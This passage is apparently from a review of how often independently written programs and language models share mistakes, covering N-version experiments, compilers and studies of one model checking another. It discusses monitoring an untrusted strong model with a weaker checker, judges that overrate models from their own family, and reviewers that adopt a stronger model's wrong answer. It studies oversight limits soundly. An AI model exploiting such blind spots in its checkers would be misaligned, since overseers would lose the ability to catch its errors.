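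The languages did lead to different mistakes. Pascal programmers rarely got the ends of a loop wrong, because they can write "for i := m to n", while C programmers have to write the starting value, the condition for continuing and the step. But someone who hasn't realised that the first number can be the larger one will mishandle that case in any language. The three languages are also fairly similar, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger benefit from languages that differ more.

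Chen and May object that the contest programs are too simple, and the versions far too numerous, to represent real practice. Most of the programs are indeed between a few dozen and a few hundred lines long. Also, weak programs weren't deliberately paired with strong ones, so the averages don't show how well a weak program checks a strong one.

Some failures stayed hidden even with an answer key. The tests for the sequence problem used numbers no larger than 50, so they could not reveal programs that fail when a number becomes too large for the computer to store. For 9,375!, van der Meulen found that the Online Judge accepted both 3 and 8 as the last nonzero digit, and he had to write his own program to find out which was right.

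### Compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. C has many independent compilers, and the programs they produce from the same code should behave the same way. The developers of Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, looked for compiler bugs by compiling each random program with several compilers, running the results and comparing the outputs. This method, called differential testing, is essentially back-to-back testing on programs that already exist. The team reported some 300 bugs in about three years.

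The method suits compilers because the test programs avoid anything the C standard leaves undefined. Each program has only one correct output, so every disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. Tests also take almost no effort to generate, and nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand.

The Csmith developers never saw two independent compilers give the same wrong output, which is a much better record than the Knight–Leveson anti-missile programs have. A likely reason is that most of the compiler bugs were deep inside the optimiser, the part that makes programs faster, where each compiler represents programs in its own way. In the anti-missile programs, more of the complexity was in the specification, which every programmer had to interpret. The developers found no set of compilers that had copied a flawed algorithm from the same textbook, though they had half expected to.

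The method can't catch a mistake that every compiler makes, no matter how many it compares. The tests also left out some of the trickier parts of C, such as the rounding of decimal numbers, where shared mistakes may be more likely. The team's earlier tests found that every compiler sometimes mishandled "volatile", a keyword that tells the compiler not to skip or combine certain memory operations, but nobody checked whether they went wrong in the same places. Some C++ compilers also use the same component, bought from an outside supplier, to read the source code, so a fault in it would appear in all of them.

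When every compiler departs from the standard in the same way, it may be unclear whether they are wrong. One example is the remainder when the most negative whole number a program can store is divided by −1. Arithmetic gives zero, and the 1999 C standard seemed to require that answer, but most compilers treated the operation as undefined. The C standards committee changed the text to match the compilers.

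## The same experiments with programs written by language models

Knight and Leveson needed students at two universities to get 27 versions of one program. Language models can now easily write dozens of versions, and in 2026 two research groups tested whether programs written this way fail independently. One group reused Knight and Leveson's 1986 specification, and the other compared solutions to 224 problems.

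### The anti-missile program again

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the specification to five coding-agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own errors. The five systems used 23 models in total. Each model made one attempt at writing the program in each of three languages, Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

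Of these, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Twelve attempts never produced the required program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave wrong results. As Shape of Code points out, the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on one million random inputs and compared all 241 results with those of a new reference program.

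Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 written by students. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the total. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, but only about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The z-value is 29.2, so chance can't explain this gap either.

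The 429 coincidences among the models' programs are 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students' programs. This comparison makes the models' programs look more diverse than they are, because it counts each input only once, no matter how many programs fail on it. The totals that Ron and colleagues publish imply that 18 programs failed together on 419 of the 429 inputs. Counting every pair of programs that fails on the same input gives 64,117 joint failures, about 550 times the number expected if programs failed independently. The same calculation for the students' programs gives 4,550, about 36 times the expected number.

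A comparison would also miss more failures. For a failure chosen at random, another program chosen at random also fails on the same input about 15% of the time, compared with 1.8% in 1986. Leaving out the worst program raises the 15% to about 30%.

### One mistake in eighteen programs

Most of the shared failures come from a mistake in geometry. Three of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the failures are concentrated in two of those three conditions. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they should have found the smallest circle that encloses them.

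The two circles are the same unless one angle of the triangle is greater than 90 degrees, in which case the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8. The mistake causes so few failures that 200 random tests have only about an 8% chance of revealing it.

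Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That doesn't explain this mistake, because whether the points fit inside a circle has a clear answer. Knight and Leveson likewise thought none of the shared faults in their experiment came from an ambiguous specification.

The explanation works better for some failures in programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These programs measured an angle the other way round from the reference program, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But the comparison function allows a tolerance that depends on the size of the numbers, so the two methods can give different results in borderline cases, and it isn't obvious that either is wrong.

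Changing the programming language did not prevent the circle mistake. Sixteen programs failed on the 419 inputs and no others, and the published figures imply that four were in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust.

Using different agent systems did not prevent shared failures either. Ron and colleagues compared the failures of each pair of programs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of the 158 from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of the 52 from the same system. All but one of these 121 pairs come from the same sixteen programs, so they are evidence of a single common mistake rather than 121 separate coincidences. The eleven Codex programs that passed the acceptance test avoided this mistake and never failed afterwards.

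### What voting gained

A majority vote among three programs fails on 131 inputs on average, about a third as many as a single program. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But much of the gain comes from outvoting the worst program. Without that program, a single program fails on 173 inputs on average, and a vote among three fails on 123. Voting reduced failures by a factor of nineteen for the students' programs.

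The vote fails on all 419 inputs whenever at least two of the three programs share the circle mistake, which happens in 31% of the possible trios. A single program chosen at random has a 38% chance of failing on those inputs, so voting helps only slightly against a mistake this common. Voting does protect against an unusually bad program, since no trio failed on more than 419 inputs. 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

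### Weak and strong programs in the new experiment

Ron and colleagues report totals detailed enough to reconstruct how pairs of weak and strong programs would perform, though they don't pair them this way themselves. The table shows failures per million inputs for six such pairs.

| Strong program (failures) | Weak program (failures) | Both fail | Exposed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
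| 419 | 435 | 0 | 419 | 435 |
| 419 | 969 | 419 | 0 | 550 |
| 419 | 10,469 | 419 | 0 | 10,050 |
| 435 | 10,469 | 0 | 435 | 10,469 |
| 969 | 10,469 | 419 | 550 | 10,050 |
| 10 | 10,469 | 0 | 10 | 10,469 |

Any of the sixteen programs that failed 419 times could be the strong program in the first three rows. The worst program exposes none of their errors, but it exposes every error of the program that failed 435 times. As with the students' programs, a checker's failure rate is a poor predictor of which errors it will reveal. A checker without the circle mistake needs an average of about 2,400 random inputs to reveal that mistake in another program.

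These pairs consist of weak and strong programs rather than weak and strong models. Each model wrote the program only once in each language, and a weak model might have written one of the 27 programs that never failed. Another attempt by the same model could contain different mistakes. The million inputs therefore give precise results for particular programs, but they don't show how well one model would check another on a new task.

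### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested many more tasks with far fewer inputs for each. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The three prompts were a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination of model, language and prompt produced 900 programs per problem.

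Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. They also discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

To measure overlap, they compare the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected if each program's failures fell on the tests at random. If there are T tests and the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of them, the expected number of shared failures is

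E = F₁F₂ / T

The score is the observed number minus E, divided by the standard deviation of the number of shared failures, which is

√[F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))]

A score of 0 means that the overlap is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected overlap is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3.

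The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, which Nogueira and colleagues take to mean that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of edge cases. The maximum score for T tests is √(T − 1), reached when two programs fail exactly the same tests. This is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.5 for the 21 edge cases. If the ordinary score is based on all ten tests, it is 68% of its maximum, while the edge-case score is about 76% of its maximum. The overlap is large in both cases, but it differs less between them than the raw scores do.

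### How much of the possible gain voting achieved

The second measure, redundancy effectiveness, compares the actual benefit of voting with the benefit it would have if failures were independent. Let R be the average reliability of the programs in a vote, where a program counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Then

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − R) / (reliability expected under independence − R)

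Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. The effectiveness of voting was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so voting achieved less than half of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated effectiveness separately for votes in which the programs shared a model, language or prompt, and for votes that mixed them.

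| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped. The overlap scores follow the same pattern. On ordinary tests, using different models lowered the score for a pair of programs by 0.36. Using different prompts lowered it by only 0.03, so asking a model for an unconventional solution evidently doesn't stop it from making its usual mistakes.

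Sampling the same model again can still expose some errors. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had GPT-4o write several programs for each task and compared their outputs. On tasks where some of the programs were wrong, two programs disagreed 33% to 40% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. With ten programs, at least two disagreed about 70% of the time, and with fifty, about 81%. On the remaining tasks, the programs agreed despite the errors.

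In Nogueira and colleagues' study, raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, increased the detection rate more than rewording the prompt did. With ten programs per task, raising it from 0.2 to 1 increased the detection rate from 54% to 81% on one set of tasks and from 56% to 76% on the other.

### Models of unequal quality

Nogueira and colleagues report results for pairs of models with very different accuracy. GPT-OSS, the strongest model in the study, wrote fully correct programs 80% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini-2.0-flash. Of all the pairs, this pair had the lowest overlap score, 0.80, and the highest effectiveness, 0.59 for votes among three and 0.69 for votes among five. Pairs of weak models overlapped most, with a score of 2.40 for Claude-3.0-Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2.

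Both measures can be misleading when one program is stronger than the other, so this result may be less encouraging than it looks for an operator who wants to check a strong model with a weaker one. Suppose a strong program fails one of ten tests and a weak program fails six, including that one. The overlap score is only 0.82, because a program that fails six tests is likely to share the strong program's failure by chance. But if both programs gave the same wrong output on the shared test, comparing them would not reveal the strong program's error.

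Effectiveness can show a gain from voting even when the weak model contributes nothing. If two correct programs from the strong model outvote a wrong one from the weak model, the vote is more reliable than the average of the three. No combination of models was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98. The best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97.

The operator needs to know how often Gemini-2.0-flash is right when GPT-OSS is wrong, and neither measure gives that. Nogueira and colleagues have published their programs and test results, so other researchers could count the exposed errors for every pair of models. The counts would cover only well-defined contest problems and would leave out the largest models, which the study did not test.

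Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen provide more direct evidence that weaker models can succeed where stronger ones fail in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025). They gave five larger models, and a smaller model from each of the same five families, ten attempts each at repairing 525 bugs in Java programs. The larger models together repaired 181 bugs, and the smaller ones repaired another 24. Those 24 are only 7% of the 344 bugs that no larger model repaired, and they are the combined total for five smaller models.

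Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also found that choosing the most similar proposals was a poor way to find a correct one. Picking the ten proposals for each bug that most resembled the rest would have produced a working repair for only 25 bugs, compared with 164 when picking ten that differed as much as possible. They measured similarity in the programs' text, so the result doesn't directly show how often programs with matching outputs are wrong.

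### Shared causes and shared failures

Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand to see whether different failures had the same cause. In one problem, programs had to work out which values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

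An operator who compares the outputs of two programs can expose failures in both, even if the same misunderstanding caused them, as long as the programs fail on different inputs. For that operator, the diversity is real, although Nogueira and colleagues call it an illusion.

In another problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. These timeouts count as coincident failures, but an operator would notice them without a second program. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. A weak model that fails this way adds false alarms when the strong model is right, but we can't tell from this example whether the weak model would catch the strong model's remaining errors.

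Models also tend to notice the same bugs in existing code. In *PROBE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna searched for known bugs nine times. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that Luna found every time, but only a 5% chance of finding one that Luna never found. If the other models had found the same number of bugs at random within each category, the chance would have been between 12% and 17%. A second model may therefore find few of the bugs that the first missed.

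Even so, a second model sometimes reveals an error that every earlier check has missed. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used models to translate code. The system had accepted an incorrect translation that produced no error message. The researchers found the error when they tried a second model to reduce costs and its translation behaved differently.

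## How often language models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of shared mistakes in language models use exam questions with existing answer keys. The models usually answer separately, and the key shows which of their matching answers are wrong.

### Measuring shared mistakes

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer, but this depends mostly on how accurate they are. Suppose two models each get 90% of 1,000 four-option questions right and make independent errors. They are both right on 810 questions and choose the same wrong option on about 3, so they match on about 813. Suppose two other models each get only 60% right, are both wrong on 300 questions, and choose the same wrong option on 250 of those. They are both right on 500, so they match on 750. The second pair agrees less often than the first, even though it shares most of its mistakes.

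One solution is to look only at the questions that both models get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong option. With four options per question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced to compare image classifiers with people, ignores which option the models choose. It counts how often they are both right or both wrong and compares this with what their accuracies would produce if their errors were independent:

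score = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 matches independence, and a score of 1 means that the models are always right and wrong together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that two models could score a perfect 1 even if they always gave different wrong answers. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the same formula but counts only identical answers as agreement. It also accounts for how likely each model is to choose each option. The observed agreement is the probability that the two answers match if each model draws its answer at random from its own probabilities.

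Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on 1,000 four-option questions. They are both wrong on 40 questions and choose the same wrong option on 30 of those. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model gives its chosen option a probability of 100%.

| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 87% | 81.3% | |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 75% | 33.3% | |
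| Error consistency | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |
| CAPA | 87% | 81.3% | 0.30 |

An operator who uses one of these models to check the other needs to know what share of the other model's errors their disagreements would reveal. None of the four measures gives this share directly. By auditing the disagreements, the operator would find 70 of the checked model's 100 errors: 60 on questions that the checker gets right and 10 where it chooses a different wrong option.

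### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers from two public leaderboards. The HuggingFace leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

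Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

They also estimated that, when two models were both wrong, having the same developer raised their agreement by 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only on HuggingFace, raised it by 8 points. Accuracy mattered too, even after they accounted for these factors. Their Helm estimates imply that two models from different companies agree on 74% of the questions they both get wrong if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, 52% if each is one standard deviation less accurate, and 58% if one is above and the other below. The corresponding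 HuggingFace figures are 45%, 39% and 37%.

Models can choose the same wrong option without sharing a misconception. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied the errors of 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a tendency to choose particular answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It depended mainly on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement between strong models. But an operator using a very small model as a checker should shuffle the options.

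### When the weaker model writes the answer key

Kim and colleagues also had one model judge others, using its own answers as the key. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it counted their correct answers as wrong wherever its own were wrong. It overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overrating was greatest for models from the judge's own company or family.

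A weak model that checks a strong one marks some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. The strong model's score is too low by the share of questions that only the weak model gets wrong, and too high by the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In the earlier example of two-answer questions, the weak model is wrong on 20% and the strong one on 2%. If their errors are independent, grading against the weak model's answers gives the strong model a score of 78.8%. With the larger overlap, the weak model is a less useful checker because the comparison exposes only a quarter of the strong model's errors, yet the score rises to 81.0%. Both scores are far below the true 98%.

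Goel and colleagues had nine Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral models judge free-form answers from 39 models on 8,707 questions, marking each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models are more similar to a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65.

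In one example, Qwen2.5-72B ranked two models in the wrong order when judging their answers. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

### Forecasts, law and science

Three studies from 2026 extend these measurements to other subjects. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, took 568 already answered questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, to estimate the probability of "yes" for each. A forecast's error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, but leaving out the 27% of questions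 where this seemed likely barely changed the result.

Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because both errors include the same outcome. Suppose two programs each choose a probability at random between 0 and 1, and half of the outcomes are yes. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and that of each program's forecasts is 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of

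(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two random number generators would therefore score about as high as these models. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5.2, on 305 four-option questions. It reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the rate at which pairs of models matched, choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random choice would give a much higher figure, such as an average of 67% for two models.

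A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro got alone. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The five questions that every model missed were not all fair tests of legal knowledge, because one depended on a document that the models never received and Manrique and colleagues classed another as ambiguous. Any checker given a question without the document it depends on is likely to get it wrong too.

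Their results also show that a very weak checker would raise more false alarms than it would catch errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29 questions wrong, and Command R, the weakest model, got 129 wrong. Since both missed the five questions that no model answered correctly, Command R could be right on at most 24 of Gemini's errors. It would also raise at least 100 false alarms by missing questions that Gemini got right.

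Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok, on ten sets of questions. Each model answered every question five times, giving up to 25 answer pairs per question for any two models. Among the answer pairs with at least one wrong answer, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this rate ran from 46.5% down to 2.1% across four pairs of models chosen to represent different parts of the range.

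They then subtracted the agreement expected by chance. They used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, rather than assuming that all wrong options are equally likely. The adjusted figure shows whether two models are unusually alike. An operator should still look at the unadjusted figure too, because when two models choose the same wrong option, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error, even if every other model chooses that option as well.

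Tieman and Markou also found a way to look for a checker without an answer key. They gave the models open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses together, which depends on how many patterns the texts share. After they corrected for which characters the texts used, the pairs with the least similar responses had an average adjusted score of 0.09 for shared mistakes, compared with 0.17 for the most similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The relationship is modest, so it could help an operator shortlist checkers but not predict how well a particular one will work.

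No choice of checker would eliminate all shared mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small downloadable models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. If a strong model from this group got 33 problems wrong, any other model in the group used as the checker would also have failed on at least 17 of them. However, the answers were free-form, so the checker might still have prompted an audit by giving a different wrong answer.

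Adding more checkers helps less than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen's statistical models predicted from those correlations that all 67 language models would fail together on only 2.1% to 2.6% of the problems.

Different models can also err in the same direction when they estimate a quantity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.59 between the errors of different small models on estimation questions, compared with 0.91 between two answers from the same model. Errors in the answer key did not explain most of the correlation between models. A different model is therefore a better check than a second answer from the same model, but its errors are still far from independent.

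### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that more accurate models had higher average CAPA scores.

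Strong models may score higher on CAPA partly because they are more confident. Two copies of a model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every two-option question would have a CAPA score of 0, because answers drawn from those probabilities would be independent. If the model instead gave its chosen answer a probability of 100% and was right on 70% of questions, two copies would score 1. Confidence can't be the whole explanation for the trend, because Goel and colleagues also found it with other measures.

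The July 2026 study of programs written by language models seems to contradict these results, because Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Much of the conflict may come from which models each study compared. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, whereas the programming study compared each strong model with all the others, most of which were weaker. Strong models' mistakes could resemble one another while differing from those of weak models.

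*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found this pattern. The models had to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The strong models were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models, and the weak ones were five small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows the average correlation between two models' errors, with each error counted as 1 and each correct answer as 0. It also includes results for 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of questions about safety.

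| Pair of models | Main test | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models from different companies | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Two weak models | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| One strong and one weak | 0.07 | 0.17 |

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes a similar pattern on other questions. It reports more dependence among closed models (those available only through their developers) than between closed and open models.

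The type of task may also matter. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether programs were correct by running them, while the other studies relied mostly on written answer keys. When a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 3% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong and all the models make independent errors. If two strong models are each actually wrong on 5% of questions, their recorded errors have a correlation of 0.33. The correlation is only 0.01 for two weak models that are each wrong on 35% of questions, and 0.06 for one strong and one weak model. A few mistakes in the key could therefore make strong models' errors look correlated even when their real errors are independent.

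Errors in the answer key probably don't explain most of Hossain and colleagues' result. At least five of the six strong models were marked wrong on the same 14 items. If the key had been wrong on all 14, about 63% of the weak models' answers to them should have been marked wrong, assuming the weak models were as accurate on those items as on the rest. The actual figure was 44%, compared with 37% across all 400 items. The 14 items seem to have been difficult mainly for the strong models.

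Strong models can agree more when both are wrong and still share fewer mistakes overall, because they are wrong less often. If two strong models are both wrong on 4% of questions and choose the same wrong option in three-quarters of those cases, comparing their answers misses the mistakes on 3% of questions. If two weaker models are both wrong on 25% and match in half of those cases, the comparison misses 12.5%. The trend Kim and Goel report means that shared errors are falling more slowly than errors overall, not that they are becoming more common.

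### A weak model and a strong one

Most of these averages include many pairs of models with similar ability, and Goel and colleagues left pairs with very different abilities out of their trend. The measures also mean something different when one model is much more accurate than the other. The table below again uses two-answer questions where the weak model is wrong on 20% and the strong one on 2%.

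| | Independent errors | Larger overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, out of 10,000 | 40 | 150 | 200 |
| Strong model's errors exposed | 80% | 25% | 0% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Tieman and Markou's unadjusted rate | 1.9% | 7.3% | 10% |

With only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong always agree, so their rate of agreement when both are wrong can't be used to measure how similar their errors are. The other scores remain low even if the weak model shares all of the strong model's errors, because the strong model doesn't make most of the weak model's errors. The weak model is then useless as a checker, even at a correlation of 0.29, which would usually look moderate.

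An operator who knows the error rates can convert a correlation r into the share of the strong model's errors that the weak model also makes. By Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula, that share is

w + r × √[w(1 − w)(1 − s) / s]

The square root is 2.8 in this example, so each additional 0.1 of correlation hides another 28% of the strong model's errors. This percentage grows as the strong model's errors become rarer.

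We can use this to estimate how well the models in Hossain and colleagues' main test would work as checkers. The strong models were wrong on about 11% of the items and the weak ones on about 34%. With a correlation of 0.07, a weak model would correctly answer about 57% of the items a strong model got wrong, compared with 66% if their errors were independent. Another strong model would correctly answer only about 46% of them.

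However, the weak model would create much more work for auditors. Out of 1,000 items, it would disagree with the strong model on about 354, and the strong model would be wrong on 62 of those. Another strong model, used as the checker, would disagree on only about 100 items and expose 51 errors. An operator with time for 100 audits would therefore find about three times as many errors with the strong checker. The weak checker is better only if someone can audit nearly all the disagreements, and even then it would expose only about 11 more errors. These estimates combine averages over many pairs, so results for individual pairs may be quite different.

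Another experiment was much less favourable to weak checkers. Goel and colleagues studied 12 pairs of small and larger models on 15 language tasks. The small models had 1 to 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the larger ones had 7 to 9 billion. After training for each task, the small models averaged 79.2% accuracy, while the larger ones, trained on correct answers, averaged 86.3%. Goel and colleagues gave 89.2% as the highest accuracy possible from combining the two models' knowledge, which appears to be the share of questions that at least one of them got right.

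If so, the small model was right on only 2.9 percentage points of the 13.7% of questions that the larger model got wrong. Comparing their answers would expose about 21% of the larger model's errors, compared with 79% if the two models' errors were independent. The models would disagree on about 13% of questions, and auditing the same number of random questions would find about 13% of the errors. Training both models for the same task may have made their mistakes more alike, as shared tests can for programs. The pairs were also closer in accuracy than those of Hossain and colleagues.

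Operators may want to use an older or smaller model from the same family as the untrusted model, since they know how its developer trained it. *CritICL* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It ranked types of failure by how common they were and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between weak and strong Qwen models, and 0.88 between weak and strong Llama models. Two models can have the same common types of failure without missing the same questions, so these correlations don't show how many errors a comparison would expose.

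Evidence on individual questions is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture agreed more when both were wrong. Hossain and colleagues found the same effect among small models on one set of questions but a slight opposite effect on another. An operator can test this for a particular pair by collecting a few hundred of the strong model's known errors on the intended task and counting how many the weak model gets right.

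## Experiments in which one model checks another

The studies of exam answers show how many mistakes two models share when neither has seen the other's work. An operator who uses one model to check the other must also decide what the checker can read. Zhang and Shrestha tested the same questions with and without showing one model the other's work, so their experiment is the closest so far to monitoring a strong model with a weaker one.

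The 48 pairs, 12 for each subject, were drawn from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered every question alone. It then read its partner's full solution, with a note that the solution might be right or wrong, and wrote a final answer. Programs did all the grading, so the scores didn't depend on any model's judgment.

### What the weaker models got right alone

On average, the weaker model was right and the stronger model wrong on 7.5% of the questions. Zhang and Shrestha call the share of these exposed errors the headroom, because always picking the right answer when either model gave it would raise the stronger model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

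The stronger models were wrong on about 39.5% of the questions, and the weaker ones exposed about 19% of those errors. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Results for individual pairs of models, calculated from the published accuracies and headroom, vary widely.

| Subject | Stronger model (accuracy) | Weaker model (accuracy) | Errors exposed | If independent |
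|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-32B (85.1%) | Qwen3-8B (80.6%) | 28% | 81% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B (80.6%) | Llama-3.1-8B (40.9%) | 6% | 41% |
| Knowledge | Qwen3-32B (69.8%) | Mistral-Small-24B (65.2%) | 27% | 65% |
| Knowledge | Qwen3-32B (69.8%) | Qwen2.5-3B (42.8%) | 18% | 43% |
| Code | Qwen3-32B (43.8%) | Mistral-Small-24B (43.3%) | 15% | 43% |
| Code | Seed-Coder-8B (43.9%) | Llama-3.2-3B (24.6%) | 7% | 25% |
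| Reasoning | Mistral-Small-24B (71.6%) | Qwen2.5-3B (55.2%) | 32% | 55% |
| Reasoning | Qwen3-32B (77.8%) | Llama-3.2-3B (43.7%) | 22% | 44% |

Comparing the two models' answers would catch more errors in practice than these figures suggest, at least in mathematics. Out of 1,000 mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B gets about 194 wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B gets only about 12 of those right. But on many of the other 182, Llama-3.1-8B may give a different wrong number, which would also prompt an audit. The published totals don't show how often this happens.

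### What happened when they read the stronger model's answer

Most of this benefit disappeared when the weaker model read the stronger model's answer. On questions that only the weaker model had got right when each worked independently, its final answer after the review was right just 17% of the time. About 65% of the right answers it lost were replaced by the stronger model's wrong answer. So in roughly 54% of the cases where two independent answers would have exposed the error, the reviewer agreed with it, and an operator would have seen no disagreement to audit.

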